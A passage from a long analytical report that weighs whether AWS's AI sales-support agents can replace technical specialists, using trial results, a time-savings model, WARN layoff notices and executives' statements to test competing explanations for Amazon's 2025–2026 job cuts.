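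A workshop is harder to hand over to an agent than a trial. The agent can prepare the slides and exercises, but on the day the specialist often has to get the bank's security and database teams, who may want different things, to agree on one design.

### Trust and product feedback

In one trial, an AI sales agent sold about as well as human chat staff. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports the trial, which covered 100 websites. On the 20 sites with staffed chat, the agent turned 11.26% of the visitors who talked to it into customers, compared with 11.20% for the human staff. The agent's cost per conversation was 1.8% of theirs. Tannenbaum ran the trial and his company, Javo, made the agent, but visitors were randomly assigned to the agent or the staff, which makes the comparison fairly strong.

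Most of those sites sold things like sofas, perfume and hotel rooms. On the three financial advisory sites, the agent only explained services and booked appointments, and human advisers did the rest. The advisory sites are much closer to the bank's case. A bank that moves its customer accounts wants to know who it can call if an audit goes badly, and may want to have met that person.

*Selling in the Wild* also describes an earlier field experiment on loan renewals, in which chatbots sold as well as proficient workers when customers did not know they were talking to software. Telling customers at the start cut purchases by more than 79.7%. The Javo agent identified itself as an AI and still matched the staff, so people may have become used to buying from software, at least for sofas. *Sell More, Play Less* (2026) tested harder selling by comparing models with salespeople of ordinary ability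 in conversations with a simulated customer. According to Tannenbaum's summary, the best models matched junior to intermediate salespeople in Chinese but did not match experts, and an AWS specialist who advises large banks is presumably an expert.

Trust also depends on the agent keeping information confidential. Without special instructions, every model that Huang and colleagues tested refused fewer than 3% of requests for confidential information, such as other customers' details or unpublished pricing. When they told Gemini 2.5 Pro to protect such information, it refused about 24% of single-message requests, and its score on ordinary customer questions fell from 39% to 33%. Field Advisor reduces this risk by limiting who can open which records. But an agent that pools specialists' experience will contain lessons from other banks' projects, and someone has to decide which of those lessons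 it may share with a competitor. If the agent shares the wrong one, AWS may learn of the leak from a customer's complaint.

An agent could do better than specialists at one part of reporting customers' needs to product teams, because it can count every question that sellers ask about a missing feature, while a specialist remembers the last few banks that complained. The count does not show why customers want the feature. Forty banks may request a new type of key hardware when they need a report that satisfies their auditors. A specialist who has sat through those meetings would know that. Misreading the request would be hard to notice, because the only effect would be that AWS spends a year building the wrong feature.

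### Who gains from AI help

*Generative AI at Work*, by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, is the best-known field study of AI help in customer support. According to Tannenbaum, it found that AI assistance made human support agents more productive, and that novices gained the most. A likely reason is that such a tool gives newcomers knowledge their experienced colleagues already have.

In technical sales, the seller is the newcomer. The agent gives the seller some of what the encryption specialist knows, so the seller can probably reply sooner and handle more customers. The specialist learns little from an agent that repeats what they already know, and benefits mainly from being interrupted less.

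Technical sales differs from customer support in two other ways that make AI help riskier. A support case usually ends quickly, and the customer can tell whether the problem is fixed, but a technical sale can take months, and a bad answer may go unnoticed for most of that time. Support workers also generally understand the product well enough to reject a silly suggestion from software, while a seller who has never configured encryption is much less able to judge one. Studies of consultants may be a better guide to this kind of work. Tannenbaum notes that the gains from AI in those studies were uneven and depended on the task.

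Specialists move between customers, so they have to learn each customer's situation as a newcomer would. AWS reports that Account Summaries helped these specialists dramatically. An agent may therefore save a specialist more time by explaining a customer, such as a bank, than by explaining a technical subject such as encryption.

### From saved minutes to jobs

To estimate how much specialist time the agent could save, one has to subtract the time spent repairing its mistakes:

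minutes saved per week = n × a × (t − r × e)

Here n is the number of questions a specialist receives in a week, a is the share that the agent takes over, and t is the time in minutes that the specialist would have spent on each. The error rate r is the share of the agent's answers that are wrong, and e is the time in minutes that the specialist needs to repair a wrong one. AWS does not appear to have published any of these numbers, so the values below are assumptions. Suppose a specialist gets 30 questions a week at 20 minutes each, the agent takes 60% of them, 10% of its answers are wrong, and each mistake costs an hour:

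30 × 0.6 × (20 − 0.1 × 60) = 18 × 14 = 252 minutes

That is 4.2 hours, or 10.5% of a 40-hour week. Among 1,000 specialists, it adds up to the working hours of about 105 full-time employees.

The result depends heavily on how often the agent is wrong and how long each mistake takes to repair. The agent saves no time when the error rate equals t divided by e, which here is one wrong answer in three. If each mistake takes three hours to repair, because the specialist has to redo a design and explain it to the bank, one wrong answer in nine is enough to cancel the saving. The table gives the full-time equivalents saved per 1,000 specialists, with the other assumptions unchanged. A negative number means the agent creates more work than it saves.

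| Wrong answers | One hour to repair each | Three hours to repair each |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 128 | 83 |
| 10% | 105 | 15 |
| 20% | 60 | −120 |
| 33.3% | 0 | −300 |

The formula also leaves out the time spent checking answers that turn out to be right. If a specialist spent five minutes checking each of the agent's answers, the saving in the first example would fall from 252 minutes to 162. The formula also counts no time for mistakes that nobody notices, so it would overrate an agent whose errors are hard to spot.

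The possible savings also have an upper limit. Thirty questions at 20 minutes each take ten hours, a quarter of the week. Even an agent that answered all of them would save at most 250 full-time equivalents per 1,000 specialists, because the rest of the week goes to other work, such as designs, trials and customers. The limit would be twice as high for specialists who spend half the week on quick questions.

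By the same calculation, Field Advisor's saving of up to two hours a week is at most 5% of a 40-hour week, or 50 full-time equivalents per 1,000 sellers. AWS applies the figure only to "large-scale sales representatives", presumably those with many customers. The time is saved on record entry, so the figure doesn't show how many technical specialists AWS could do without.

Even if the estimate is right, saved hours don't automatically become job cuts. The 105 full-time equivalents consist of about four hours from each of 1,000 people in different fields. If AWS has ten encryption specialists who can cover for one another, nine could probably do the work of ten. If it has only two specialists in a rarer field, saving a tenth of each one's time doesn't free up a whole job, and dismissing one would leave the other with nearly twice the work.

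AWS may also prefer to use the saved time to sell more. Its staff had generated more than 100,000 Account Summaries by the time it described the tool, and sellers reported saving an average of 35 minutes on each. That comes to about 58,000 hours, or 28 years of full-time work for one person. AWS presented this as more time for customers, and reported that sellers who used the summaries created sales opportunities worth 4.9% more. Keen sellers may have been quicker to try the tool, so it may not have caused the whole increase. But if AWS believes the figure, it has a reason to keep the people whose time the tool saves.

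Quick answers could also lead sellers to ask more questions. A seller who used to guess, or let a minor point go, can now just ask the agent, and some of those extra questions will still reach a specialist. In the first example, once the agent is in use, each question takes the specialist an average of 11.6 minutes, including repairs and the 40% of questions that the agent doesn't take. If sellers asked 52 questions a week instead of 30, the specialist would be as busy as before the agent was introduced.

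## Which jobs were cut, and when

The hours an agent saves are relevant to the layoffs only if Amazon laid off people who answered technical questions. Amazon laid off some specialists in July 2025 and probably more in January 2026, but it has not published a number for either round. Software engineers are the largest group in the public records of the cuts, and their work has little to do with sellers' questions.

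### AWS cuts in 2024 and 2025

In April 2024 AWS cut "several hundred" jobs in sales, marketing and global services, according to Digital Commerce 360 (2024), a trade publication on online retail. AWS launched Field Advisor for the same departments that month. It also cut a few hundred jobs in the team behind the technology in Amazon's physical stores. AWS described the cuts as streamlining and was still hiring for thousands of other roles.

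Campus Technology's *AWS Plans to Lay Off Hundreds of Tech, Sales, and Marketing Staff* (2024) reported that the sales cuts fell particularly on training and certification, the staff who run courses and exams for people learning to use AWS. Their work did not overlap closely with that of Field Advisor's users. A trainer may know a lot about encryption, but a seller with an urgent customer question would not normally call one. The round was also small relative to the sales team, which Gardizy had put at more than 60,000 people a few months earlier. Even 600 lost jobs would have been about 1% of that team.

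The next round directly cut specialist jobs. On the morning of Thursday, July 17, 2025, AWS employees received emails telling them that they no longer had jobs and that their computers would soon stop working. Bensinger and Singh, writing for Reuters, reported that hundreds of jobs or more were cut, but could not establish the full scope. Specialists were the only group they identified. Malik (2025), in *Amazon’s AWS cuts hundreds of jobs amid strategic review, downplays AI role*, named specialists among several affected teams. AWS confirmed only that it was eliminating "some roles across particular teams".

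This is the clearest published report of specialists losing their jobs, and it came out eight months before the story about the agent. But the specialists it describes sound more like sales staff than engineers, and it is unclear how many of the hundreds of people cut were specialists of either kind.

### The 30,000 corporate jobs

The two largest rounds covered all of Amazon. The company announced about 14,000 corporate job cuts on October 28, 2025, and about 16,000 more on January 28, 2026. In its January message to staff, Amazon did not break down the total by business unit or type of job. The Office of Senator Gallego (2025) had published a letter asking Amazon for the October figures by business unit, job category and state, with a deadline of December 15. Amazon does not appear to have published them.

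The best information on the October round comes from notices that Amazon had to file with individual states. CNBC reviewed the notices for New York, California, New Jersey and Washington, which covered about 4,700 jobs, and found that nearly 40% were engineering jobs, according to Asianet Newsable's *Amazon’s Massive Layoffs Hit Mid-Level Software Engineers The Most*. Washington, Amazon's home state, accounted for 2,303 of those jobs. More than 600 of the Washington jobs were in software development, according to Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025).

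GeekWire, a technology news site in Seattle, also found many recruiters and human resources staff in the October notice. The round cut legal, tax and advertising sales jobs too. Advertising salespeople sell ad space, so they don't need to know technical details such as how a database encrypts its backups.

There is clearer evidence that the January round affected AWS. Employees of several AWS units told Reuters that they had lost their jobs, according to a version of its report on CIO Africa. The day before the announcement, Amazon had accidentally sent some AWS staff an email that seemed to call the layoffs "Project Dawn". Sharma (2026), in *Amazon AWS VP Greg Pearson Sends Emotional Memo to Staff*, reported that the head of AWS's worldwide sales and marketing had urged the remaining employees to "take care of each other". The memo suggests that the sales organisation lost people, but it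 does not show how many left or what jobs they did.

### What a WARN notice shows

The state notices are named after the Worker Adjustment and Retraining Notification (WARN) Act, a federal law that makes large employers announce mass layoffs at least 60 days ahead. Some states have their own versions. Washington's applies when an employer lays off 50 or more full-time workers at one site within 30 days, according to the Washington Employment Security Department's *When Washington's version of the WARN Act applies*. The employer must tell the state how many people will lose their jobs, when, and what their job titles are. The state then publishes the notice without the employees' names.

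These lists can be exact. When Amazon (2026) told Virginia on January 28 that it was closing five grocery stores, it attached a table of the job titles at each store and the number of people who held each one. The Fairfax store had 90 people titled "Retail Store Associate I", 30 titled "Food Production Associate I", and four managers of various grades. The titles are specific enough to tell roughly what the store's staff did.

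Job titles are less informative for office jobs. Washington does not ask employers to name the business unit, so a solutions architect from AWS and one from another part of Amazon can appear on the same line. A title also doesn't show whether someone spent the week answering sellers' questions or building trials for one large customer. The notice doesn't show who or what does the work afterwards. New York asks employers about automation, but Washington does not require similar information.

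The numbers in a notice can also overstate the final losses. In its Washington notice of January 2026, Amazon said that people who found another job inside the company before their leaving date would stay employed, and it was offering most US staff 90 days to look for one. The published figure is the number of people who might leave, so the number who did is probably lower.

Amazon set the departures in that notice for April 28 through late June, so most of those people were still formally on the payroll when The Information reported on the agent on March 24, though they had probably stopped working. Another notice became public in July 2026, but Amazon had told the employees in May and early June. Comparing filing dates with software release dates could therefore easily put the timing off by a month or two.

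### The Washington notice of January 2026

The January notice covers 2,198 jobs, more than 1,400 of them in Seattle and most of the rest in nearby Bellevue. More than half were in Amazon's core product and engineering organisations, according to GeekWire, and software development was the largest category. The others were in business intelligence, sales, marketing, infrastructure, testing, human resources, design and other support work.

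CRN's *Amazon Layoffs Hit Software Developers, Engineers, Directors And Managers In Washington* names many of the titles, and three of them are fairly close to specialist work:

- **Solutions architect.** This is the best match, and it may also cover specialists themselves. The data protection specialist whom Amazon advertised for in the spring had the title "Specialist SA", and SA stands for solutions architect.
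- **Technical business developer.** The title suggests someone who looks for new business in a technical field, which would make it closer to a sales specialist than to an engineer.
- **Partner sales manager.** At AWS, this would be someone who sells jointly with outside firms. That work resembles what the Partner Central agents do much more than what the specialist-knowledge agent does.

The three titles were probably a small minority of the 2,198 jobs cut, though neither CRN nor GeekWire gives a number for any of them. More than half of the jobs were in product and engineering, and the rest were divided among many functions. CRN reports that Amazon cut hundreds of software development engineers. Technical business developers appear in a group of seven titles, most of them kinds of engineer, that together lost hundreds of jobs. CRN lists solutions architects among several "other large areas"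 of cuts, along with applied scientists, designers and sales operations, which could mean a few dozen people or well over a hundred.

Even an exact count could not be scaled up to the whole round. For example, if 66 of the 2,198 people, or 3%, had one of the three titles (an invented figure), it would not follow that Amazon cut 480 such jobs altogether, or 3% of 16,000.

Washington is a poor sample of Amazon's jobs because Seattle is the headquarters, where many people design and build products, while sellers and the specialists who visit customers presumably work near those customers. Sellers and specialists could therefore make up a smaller share of the cuts in Washington than in the company as a whole. Overall, the cuts seem to have fallen about as heavily in Washington as elsewhere. The state had about 14% of the January cuts, and the Seattle region has roughly 14% of Amazon's corporate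 staff, or more than 50,000 of about 350,000 people.

Many solutions architects are generalists, and some may not work for AWS at all, so counting all of them as specialists would make the specialist share too high. The count would also miss specialists with official titles such as "senior security consultant", which would make the share too low. There is no good way to tell whether these errors cancel out.

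Notices from other states would help only a little. The unofficial database *US WARN layoff notices* also has Amazon notices from January 2026 for California, New York and New Jersey. Together with the 2,198 in Washington, they cover about 3,000 jobs, less than a fifth of the 16,000. Some of those 3,000 may be shop workers, since SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Amazon announced the closure of 72 stores in the same week. The database lacks the Virginia notice, but most of the January cuts still seem to have happened in places with no public list of job titles, including other countries.

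### The evidence about specialists in January

Soon after the January announcement, two AWS executives wrote to staff that they had finished notifying the affected people in the United States and Canada. But when CRN asked how many AWS employees had lost their jobs, and in which roles and parts of the business, AWS declined to answer, according to CRN's *AWS Layoffs Hit US And Canada Employees As Amazon Sheds 16,000 Jobs*.

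The claim that the cuts included technical specialists therefore depends on unnamed sources in The Information's article. There may be only one such source, since the one McNamee mentions could well be the former employee TradingPedia mentions.

The claim is still likely to be true. The Washington notice shows that Amazon cut solutions architects, and AWS had cut specialists six months earlier. It would also be odd if a round this large had included no one from a group of several thousand people. CRN calculates that the January cuts removed about 4.5% of Amazon's corporate workforce. If AWS had 3,000 specialists (the reports give only "thousands"), it would have lost about 135 of them at that rate.

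A loss of 135 specialist jobs would be about the same rate as for Amazon office workers overall, while a loss of 1,000 would mean that AWS had targeted specialists in particular. The published evidence is consistent with 135. It doesn't quite rule out 1,000, but that figure would be hard to reconcile with the reports of hundreds of cuts across all the sales and business groups involved.

### Smaller rounds in 2026

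Amazon kept cutting jobs after January, but none of the later rounds is known to have included AWS's specialists. In early March it cut about 100 white-collar jobs in robotics, according to Interactive Brokers' *Amazon Eliminates 100 White Collar Jobs In Robotics Team* (2026). In July it confirmed cuts in the unit that builds its large AI models but gave no number, according to Millward's *Amazon Confirms AGI Layoffs Ahead Of Q2 Earnings Report* (2026).

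Two layoff notices in Washington don't show whether AWS sales staff were among those cut. The one that became public in July covered 57 people, including 16 software engineers. Amazon told GeekWire that most of the businesses involved had lost fewer than five employees each, and a few AWS sales staff could be among them. The notice also listed "investigation specialists", who have no obvious connection to AWS's specialists, so searching these filings for "specialist" would turn up the wrong people. A second notice, dated August 31, covered 121 jobs. KIRO 7, a Seattle television station, counted 53 in Bellevue, 35 in Seattle, 32 in Sumner and one remote, but that breakdown doesn't show whether any were at AWS.

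The autumn cuts were mostly in retail. Amazon confirmed hundreds of job cuts in October, on teams including customer service, retail engineering and "selling partner support", according to *Amazon confirms job cuts impacting hundreds of employees in retail unit* (Bishop, 2026). Selling partners are the merchants on Amazon's shopping site, not the firms that sell AWS services. A November notice for 95 jobs in Washington should not count as a separate round, because Amazon said those jobs were part of cuts it had already announced.

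The latest round came on December 1, while AWS was holding re:Invent. It affected fewer than 1,000 people in teams for books, Kindle, Amazon Business and human resources, according to Reuters, as cited in EconoTimes' *Amazon Confirms Corporate Job Cuts During AWS re:Invent* (2026). Amazon Business sells office supplies and other goods to companies, so its sales staff don't work for AWS. Amazon confirmed to KIRO 7 that most of the cuts were in retail, e-commerce and human resources (*Amazon lays off hundreds of corporate employees*, 2026). A few may have been in other areas, but the rounds that matter for specialists are still those of July 2025 and January 2026.

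### The cuts and the agents by date

Each cut in the table below is dated to when Amazon told its staff or confirmed the cut publicly, or to the WARN notice if no other date is known. Many people left months later. The agents' dates are less precise, because AWS may use an internal tool for some time before writing about it. The rebuilt Field Advisor was already in use when AWS described it in May 2026, and the specialist-knowledge agent has no known release date.

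| Date | Job cuts | AWS sales agents |
|---|---|---|
| April 2024 | Several hundred in AWS sales, marketing and global services, particularly in training; a few hundred in store technology | AWS launches Field Advisor |
| October 2024 | | AWS adds an assistant for account plans to Field Advisor |
| July 17, 2025 | At least hundreds at AWS, including specialists | |
| October 28, 2025 | About 14,000 corporate jobs across Amazon | |
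| January 28, 2026 | About 16,000 corporate jobs across Amazon, including technical specialists according to unnamed sources | |
| Early March 2026 | About 100 in robotics | |
| March 16, 2026 | | AWS releases the Partner Central agents |
| March 24, 2026 | | The Information reports that AWS is building the specialist-knowledge agent |
| May 2026 | | AWS describes the rebuilt Field Advisor |
| May to early June 2026 | 57 in Washington State, across many teams | |
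| July 2026 | An undisclosed number in the unit that builds large AI models | |
| August 31, 2026 (notice) | 121 in Washington State | |
| Early October 2026 | Hundreds, mainly in retail | |
| December 1, 2026 | Fewer than 1,000, mostly in retail, e-commerce and human resources | |

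## Whether automation explains the cuts

The first report of the specialist-knowledge agent came only eight weeks after Amazon's January 2026 layoffs. There are four plausible accounts of how the two are related. An early version of the agent may already have been doing the specialists' work. AWS may have cut the jobs because it expected AI to do that work soon. It may have built the agent afterwards, to cover work that nobody was left to do. Or the cuts may have had other aims, such as removing layers of management or paying for data centres.

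Each account leads one to expect different things:

| Explanation | Timing | Hiring | Workload | Internal documents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent already did the work | Sellers use the agent regularly before the cuts | No new specialists in the fields it covers | Specialists get fewer questions before the cuts | Usage and accuracy figures that justify the cuts |
| AWS expected AI to do the work | Cuts first, a working agent later | Vacancies stay open and managers point to AI | Remaining specialists are busier until the agent works | Staffing targets that assume future savings |
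| AWS built the agent to cover undone work | The project starts after the cuts | Some rehiring, or contractors | Questions pile up after the cuts | Requests for a tool that mention the backlog |
| The cuts had other causes | No particular pattern | Hiring shifts to favoured fields | Depends on which work AWS drops | Cost or management targets that apply with or without an agent |

Outsiders know part of the timing and a little about the hiring. Amazon has published nothing about specialists' workload or how it planned the cuts, so the evidence on both comes from a few employees.

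### Why the dates settle little

The agent could have influenced the cuts even though AWS was still building it in March, after they were made. The known dates are mostly those of announcements, and a company plans layoffs and starts software projects well before it announces either. In the January message to staff that Amazon published, Beth Galetti, its head of human resources, wrote that many teams had settled their changes in October and that others "did not complete that work until now". AWS may therefore have started choosing which specialists to let go in the autumn of 2025. Whether the agent influenced those choices depends on what managers believed about it at that time, and no one has reported when the project began.

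Three of the four explanations also fit the same order of events, in which a company cuts jobs first and finishes the agent later. The company may cut jobs in the hope that AI will do the work, or it may run into a backlog after the layoff and build the agent in a hurry. If it does both for unrelated reasons, they could easily happen in that order by chance.

The timing may well be a coincidence, because AWS so often launched tools and cut jobs. In April 2024, for example, it launched Field Advisor and cut sales jobs, but the cuts particularly affected trainers, whose work the tool didn't do.

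Comparing teams would give much better evidence of whether automation explains the cuts. If the agent took over most of the questions in one field and AWS then cut specialists there, while a similar field without an agent kept its questions and its staff, automation would be the likely cause. AWS could make this comparison from its own records.

### What Amazon has said about the causes

In June 2025 Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, wrote to staff that the company would need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in other types of jobs. CRN's *Amazon Layoffs* quotes him as expecting AI to "reduce our total corporate workforce" over the next few years. He added that it was hard to know exactly where the numbers would end up. The memo gave no figures, but Jassy had more power than anyone else to bring about the reduction it forecast.

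AWS cut specialists the month after Jassy's memo and said it had reviewed its organisation and priorities, according to TechRepublic's *Amazon's AI Revolution Leaves Some AWS Workers Behind* (2025). The memo probably came too soon before the cuts to have caused them, though Jassy may have been describing plans that managers already had.

In her October 2025 memo, posted on Amazon's website, Galetti explained the 14,000 job cuts as a way to reduce bureaucracy, remove layers and move resources to the company's "biggest bets". To explain why a successful company was cutting jobs, she wrote that AI was letting companies innovate much faster and that Amazon had to be "organized more leanly" to keep up. She expected further "efficiency gains" in 2026 and referred to what "Andy talked about earlier this year", probably the June memo in which Jassy had also used "efficiency gains" to describe savings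 from AI.

Two days later Jassy told investors that the cuts were "not even really AI-driven, not right now at least". *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon's 14,000 layoffs weren't about cutting costs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reported that he also said they weren't really driven by money, and gave culture as the reason. His claim about money is hard to reconcile with a memo about moving resources to the biggest bets, since moving resources is a financial decision even if the total stays the same.

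In January 2026 Jassy gave an interview at the World Economic Forum in Davos, which The Information published on January 20 as *Amazon CEO Andy Jassy on OpenAI, Trump & AI Commerce*. *Amazon lays off 16,000 employees in major reduction of force* (Nickelsburg, 2026) reports that he said Amazon was not replacing laid-off workers with AI. He blamed hiring during the pandemic, which had created so many layers that staff held meetings to prepare for meetings. Amazon announced the next 16,000 cuts eight days after the interview was published. Taken literally, his statement covers people who had already lost their jobs, not the specialists who were about to, though he presumably knew about the coming cuts. Galetti's memo about the 16,000 cuts repeated the points about layers and bureaucracy and didn't mention AI.

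These positions don't strictly contradict each other, since a chief executive can expect AI to shrink the workforce in a few years and cut jobs for other reasons now. The phrase "not right now at least" fits this explanation well. Jassy seems to have kept to his forecast. When CNBC asked him about Block, a payments company that cut more than 4,000 jobs in a reorganisation around AI, he said such changes might become more common, according to Business Chief's *Andy Jassy on 'Working Through' the AI Jobs Transition*.

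Amazon's denial is also somewhat easier to believe because it runs against one of the company's commercial interests. AWS sells AI agents to other companies, and saying that its own agents did the work of its experts would be good advertising. Investors might have liked it too. But admitting it would also have frightened the remaining staff and given politicians a reason to attack the company, including Senator Gallego, who was already asking for details of the October cuts.

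### What "vast majority" leaves open

In March, AWS told The Information that "AI was not the reason behind the vast majority of recent role reductions", McNamee reported. Amazon had used nearly the same sentence about the 16,000 January cuts in an emailed statement to the Associated Press, whose story Carrier Management (2026) published. Both statements also contain the same line about layers, ownership and bureaucracy. AWS seems to have answered a question about its sales groups with a sentence Amazon had written about the whole company.

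The denial therefore doesn't show whether AI caused the specialists' job losses. If "vast majority" means 95%, AI could have been the reason for 1,500 of the 30,000 cuts, or for 800 of the 16,000 in January. The reported losses in AWS's sales and business groups were in the hundreds, so AI could have caused all of them and the denial would still be true. Even if "vast majority" means 99%, AI could have caused 300 of the 30,000 cuts, well above the rough estimate of 135 specialist jobs lost in January.

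The words "the reason" are also ambiguous. Suppose a manager had to cut ten jobs to meet a budget and chose ten specialists because an agent would soon answer many of the questions they handle. Amazon could fairly call the budget the reason for the cuts, even though AI determined which jobs were cut.

The sentence also implies that AI was the reason for a small minority of the cuts, because otherwise Amazon could have denied it outright. The wording may only reflect a lawyer's caution about 30,000 separate decisions. But Amazon does not appear to have said which jobs were in that minority, and a group whose work it was openly automating is a natural place to look for them.

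### Whether the agent was already doing the work

The agent could have replaced specialists before January only if sellers were already relying on it in 2025, but AWS was still developing it in March 2026. Some sellers may have had a test version. Field Advisor had also been answering product questions since 2024, so software was probably already handling some of the easiest questions that specialists used to answer.

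Saving employees time doesn't by itself remove a job. Karan Girotra, a professor of management at Cornell University, told the Associated Press that most of the gains from AI go to individual employees, who finish their work earlier. An employer needs time to reorganize its management before it can run with fewer people, and he wasn't convinced that Amazon had done so. At AWS, a specialist who gets five fewer questions a week may spend longer on a bank's trial.

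AWS also kept advertising for specialists, which it would have had little reason to do if an agent had already made them unnecessary. The advertisements are weaker evidence against partial replacement, since AWS could have let go of specialists who mainly answered routine questions and then hired a smaller number for difficult customers.

This is the easiest of the four explanations to reject, at least in its full form.

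### Whether AWS cut jobs because it expected AI to do the work

There is better evidence for expectations about AI as an explanation. Jassy had announced them in June 2025, and Galetti apparently referred back to them in October. Two senior Amazon employees told Nickelsburg that managers now expected staff to use AI to do the extra work when their teams shrank. The employees shared screenshots of a dashboard that managers allegedly used to track how often each person used the tools, and expected the figures to count in performance reviews. Amazon denied that it evaluates people on their use of AI.

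N. Lee Plumb, who led "AI enablement" for his team at Amazon until the January layoffs, told the Associated Press that managers got a report on people who weren't using the company's AI coding tool and talked to them about it. So Amazon very probably tracked AI use, whatever it did with the results.

Plumb doubted that AI explained the layoffs. He said only five people in the company used the coding tool more than he did or had reached more of its milestones, and he lost his job anyway. He suggested that a company with too many staff could cut some of them and credit AI to give investors a better story. His case is slight evidence against the view that Amazon was counting on AI, because a company counting on AI would presumably keep the people who teach their colleagues to use it. But he worked on pay systems, not technical sales, and he was running for Congress on a platform about jobs,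 which gave him a reason to speak publicly.

The main weakness in this evidence is that it describes what happened after the teams shrank. A manager who loses two of ten people for budget reasons will probably also tell the other eight to use AI. Showing that the expectation caused the cut would require a plan made beforehand, such as one to reduce the encryption team from ten to eight because the agent would take 40% of its questions. Nobody has reported such a plan. Nickelsburg's two employees also may not work for AWS.

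The former AWS employees who spoke to The Information address the specialists' jobs most directly, because they saw the automation as aimed at the work of the groups that had lost people. Their account is consistent with AWS cutting jobs in anticipation of the agent, but also with AWS being short of specialists and then building a tool to help.

### Whether AWS built the agent to fill the gap

Eight weeks could have been long enough to start such a project, since AWS can connect a finished agent to Field Advisor with one entry in a configuration file. If the agent was a stopgap, sellers would probably have waited longer for answers in February and March, and someone at AWS would probably have asked for a tool because of the delays. No account of the agent mentions longer waits or such a request.

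Customers had also complained about AWS's technical help, which gave the company an older reason to build the agent. The design is also awkward for a stopgap, because an agent that pools specialists' knowledge is easiest to build while they are still there to explain it. A company that started after they left would have to work from what they had written down.

The cuts may still have made an existing project more urgent. Outsiders would find this hard to detect, because only the engineers whose deadline moved would have noticed a change.

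### Management layers and pandemic hiring

If Amazon mainly wanted to remove layers of management, many of the people who left should have been managers. According to GeekWire, more than 500 of the 2,303 people in the October 2025 notice for Washington State, or about 22%, had manager-level titles. That gives Amazon's explanation some support. But many people with "manager" in their title, such as product managers, supervise nobody. The largest group in the notice was software engineers, most of whom presumably had no staff either. The 22% could also be higher or lower than the share of Amazon's employees who had such titles before the cuts.

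Specialists are an even worse fit, since most of them probably advise people rather than manage them. They do form a layer in a looser sense, as one step in the chain of hand-offs for a customer's question. If AWS regards that chain as bureaucracy, it can remove a step by giving the seller another way to get the answer, which is the agent's purpose. "Reducing bureaucracy" and "automating specialists' work" could then describe the same decision.

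Over-hiring explains some of the job cuts better than others. Amazon's total headcount, most of it outside the offices, roughly doubled between 2019 and 2024. Matt McClain, who planned staffing for its recruiters and lost his job in October, told Nickelsburg that the company had hired the people it needed at the time and later needed fewer. That makes sense for recruiters, who have less to do when hiring slows. It is less convincing for AWS's technical sales staff. CRN reported that AWS's revenue was growing by 20% a year in the third quarter of 2025, and more customers usually have more questions.

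Still, Amazon can make cuts on this scale without AI. It eliminated about 27,000 corporate jobs between late 2022 and early 2023, when ChatGPT was a few months old and no AI agent could have answered technical sales questions, such as a bank's questions about encryption keys.

### Paying for data centres

Many outside analysts look at Amazon's spending instead. In February 2026 the company told investors that its capital expenditure, which covers lasting assets such as buildings and chips, would exceed $200 billion that year. Fortune (2026) put the increase at 60% and noted that Amazon's shares at first fell on the news. By July Amazon was also borrowing tens of billions of dollars for its AI expansion, according to eWeek's *Amazon Cuts AGI Jobs While AI Spending Keeps Climbing* (2026). Andy Challenger, whose firm counts layoffs, told Nickelsburg that such investments put companies under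 a lot of pressure to make cuts, but that it was much less clear whether the companies were really replacing people with AI.

The layoffs could not have paid for the data centres, because salaries are small next to those sums. If each of the 30,000 jobs cost Amazon $250,000 a year (an assumed figure that includes shares and benefits), cutting them all would save $7.5 billion a year, less than 4% of the $200 billion.

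The savings could do more for reported profits, because accountants spread the cost of equipment over its lifetime. Amazon is spending $200 billion, up 60%, or about $75 billion, from the year before. If everything it buys with the extra money lasts six years, that adds $12.5 billion a year to reported costs, and savings of $7.5 billion would offset more than half of it. Executives worried about investors' reaction to the spending would then have a reason to make the cuts, even though Jassy told investors that the October round wasn't really about money.

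If this explanation is right, Amazon would be expected to cut jobs in many departments, whether or not an agent could do the work, and to keep hiring in the fields it cares about most. The public record fits this fairly well. The cuts reached recruiters, lawyers and advertising salespeople. In July 2026 they also reached people who train Amazon's own AI models, whom no sales agent could replace, and Amazon said it was focusing on the work that mattered most to customers. AWS also advertised jobs for security and AI experts. Gartner's *AI-Driven, Talent-Focused* (2025) similarly interprets the October round as a "talent remix" that moved resources to priority areas and probably did not result directly from AI making staff more productive.

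Verdict, a business technology site, argued that AI was nevertheless the reason for the cuts, because Amazon had to keep its finances healthy enough to continue borrowing for data centres. In that sense, a specialist who says "AI took my job" could be right even if software never answered any of the questions they used to get. If Verdict is right, AWS would have made much the same cuts without the agent.

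### How several explanations can be true at once

A layoff involves at least three decisions, and each can have a different cause. Someone decides how many jobs to cut, managers decide whose jobs to cut, and the remaining employees decide how to work without their former colleagues.

Suppose Amazon's leaders tell every division to reduce its office staff by 5% because data centres are expensive. The head of an AWS sales group with 200 specialists has to cut ten jobs. Four of them belong to managers with very small teams. The other six belong to specialists in fields where sellers mostly ask simple questions, because an agent should be able to answer those by the summer. In March the remaining specialists can't keep up, so AWS launches the agent earlier than planned.

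In that invented example, capital spending determined how many jobs were cut, the wish for fewer layers and the expectation of AI determined who left, and AWS changed the agent's schedule to fill a gap. AWS could be telling the truth when it says that AI was not the reason for the vast majority of the cuts, and so could a laid-off specialist who says that the agent was aimed at their work. Evidence for the data-centre explanation therefore does not rule out automation.

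The published figures are not enough to determine whether AWS cut specialists at a much higher rate than other office workers. If it did, the agent would be one of the likelier reasons.

### New York's question about automation

New York is the only state where Amazon has had to address this question on an official form. Since March 2025, the state's WARN notice form has included a checkbox for whether "technological innovation or automation" contributed to the layoffs. Employers that check it must name the technology, according to National Law Review's *New York WARN Act* (2026).

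Amazon did not mark the box giving AI as a reason for its layoffs in New York, according to HR Grapevine's *NYC labor data reveals zero cases of AI-driven layoffs*. By February 2026 the state had received more than 750 notices from 162 employers, covering nearly 28,300 workers, and none gave AI as a reason, according to Government Technology's *How many companies in N.Y. have reported replacing employees with AI?* The count was still zero after the first full year. *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026) repeated that result on December 3, and there appears to be no newer count.

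Zero is a suspicious result because employers do blame AI elsewhere. Challenger's firm counted 54,694 US job cuts that employers attributed to AI in the first eleven months of 2025, and 142,393, or 21% of all cuts, in the same months of 2026. Some companies presumably tell investors about AI more readily than they tell a labour department. Bloomberg Government's *AI's Power to Replace Workers Faces New Scrutiny, Starting in NY* (2025) identified employers' reluctance as an obstacle before the box existed.

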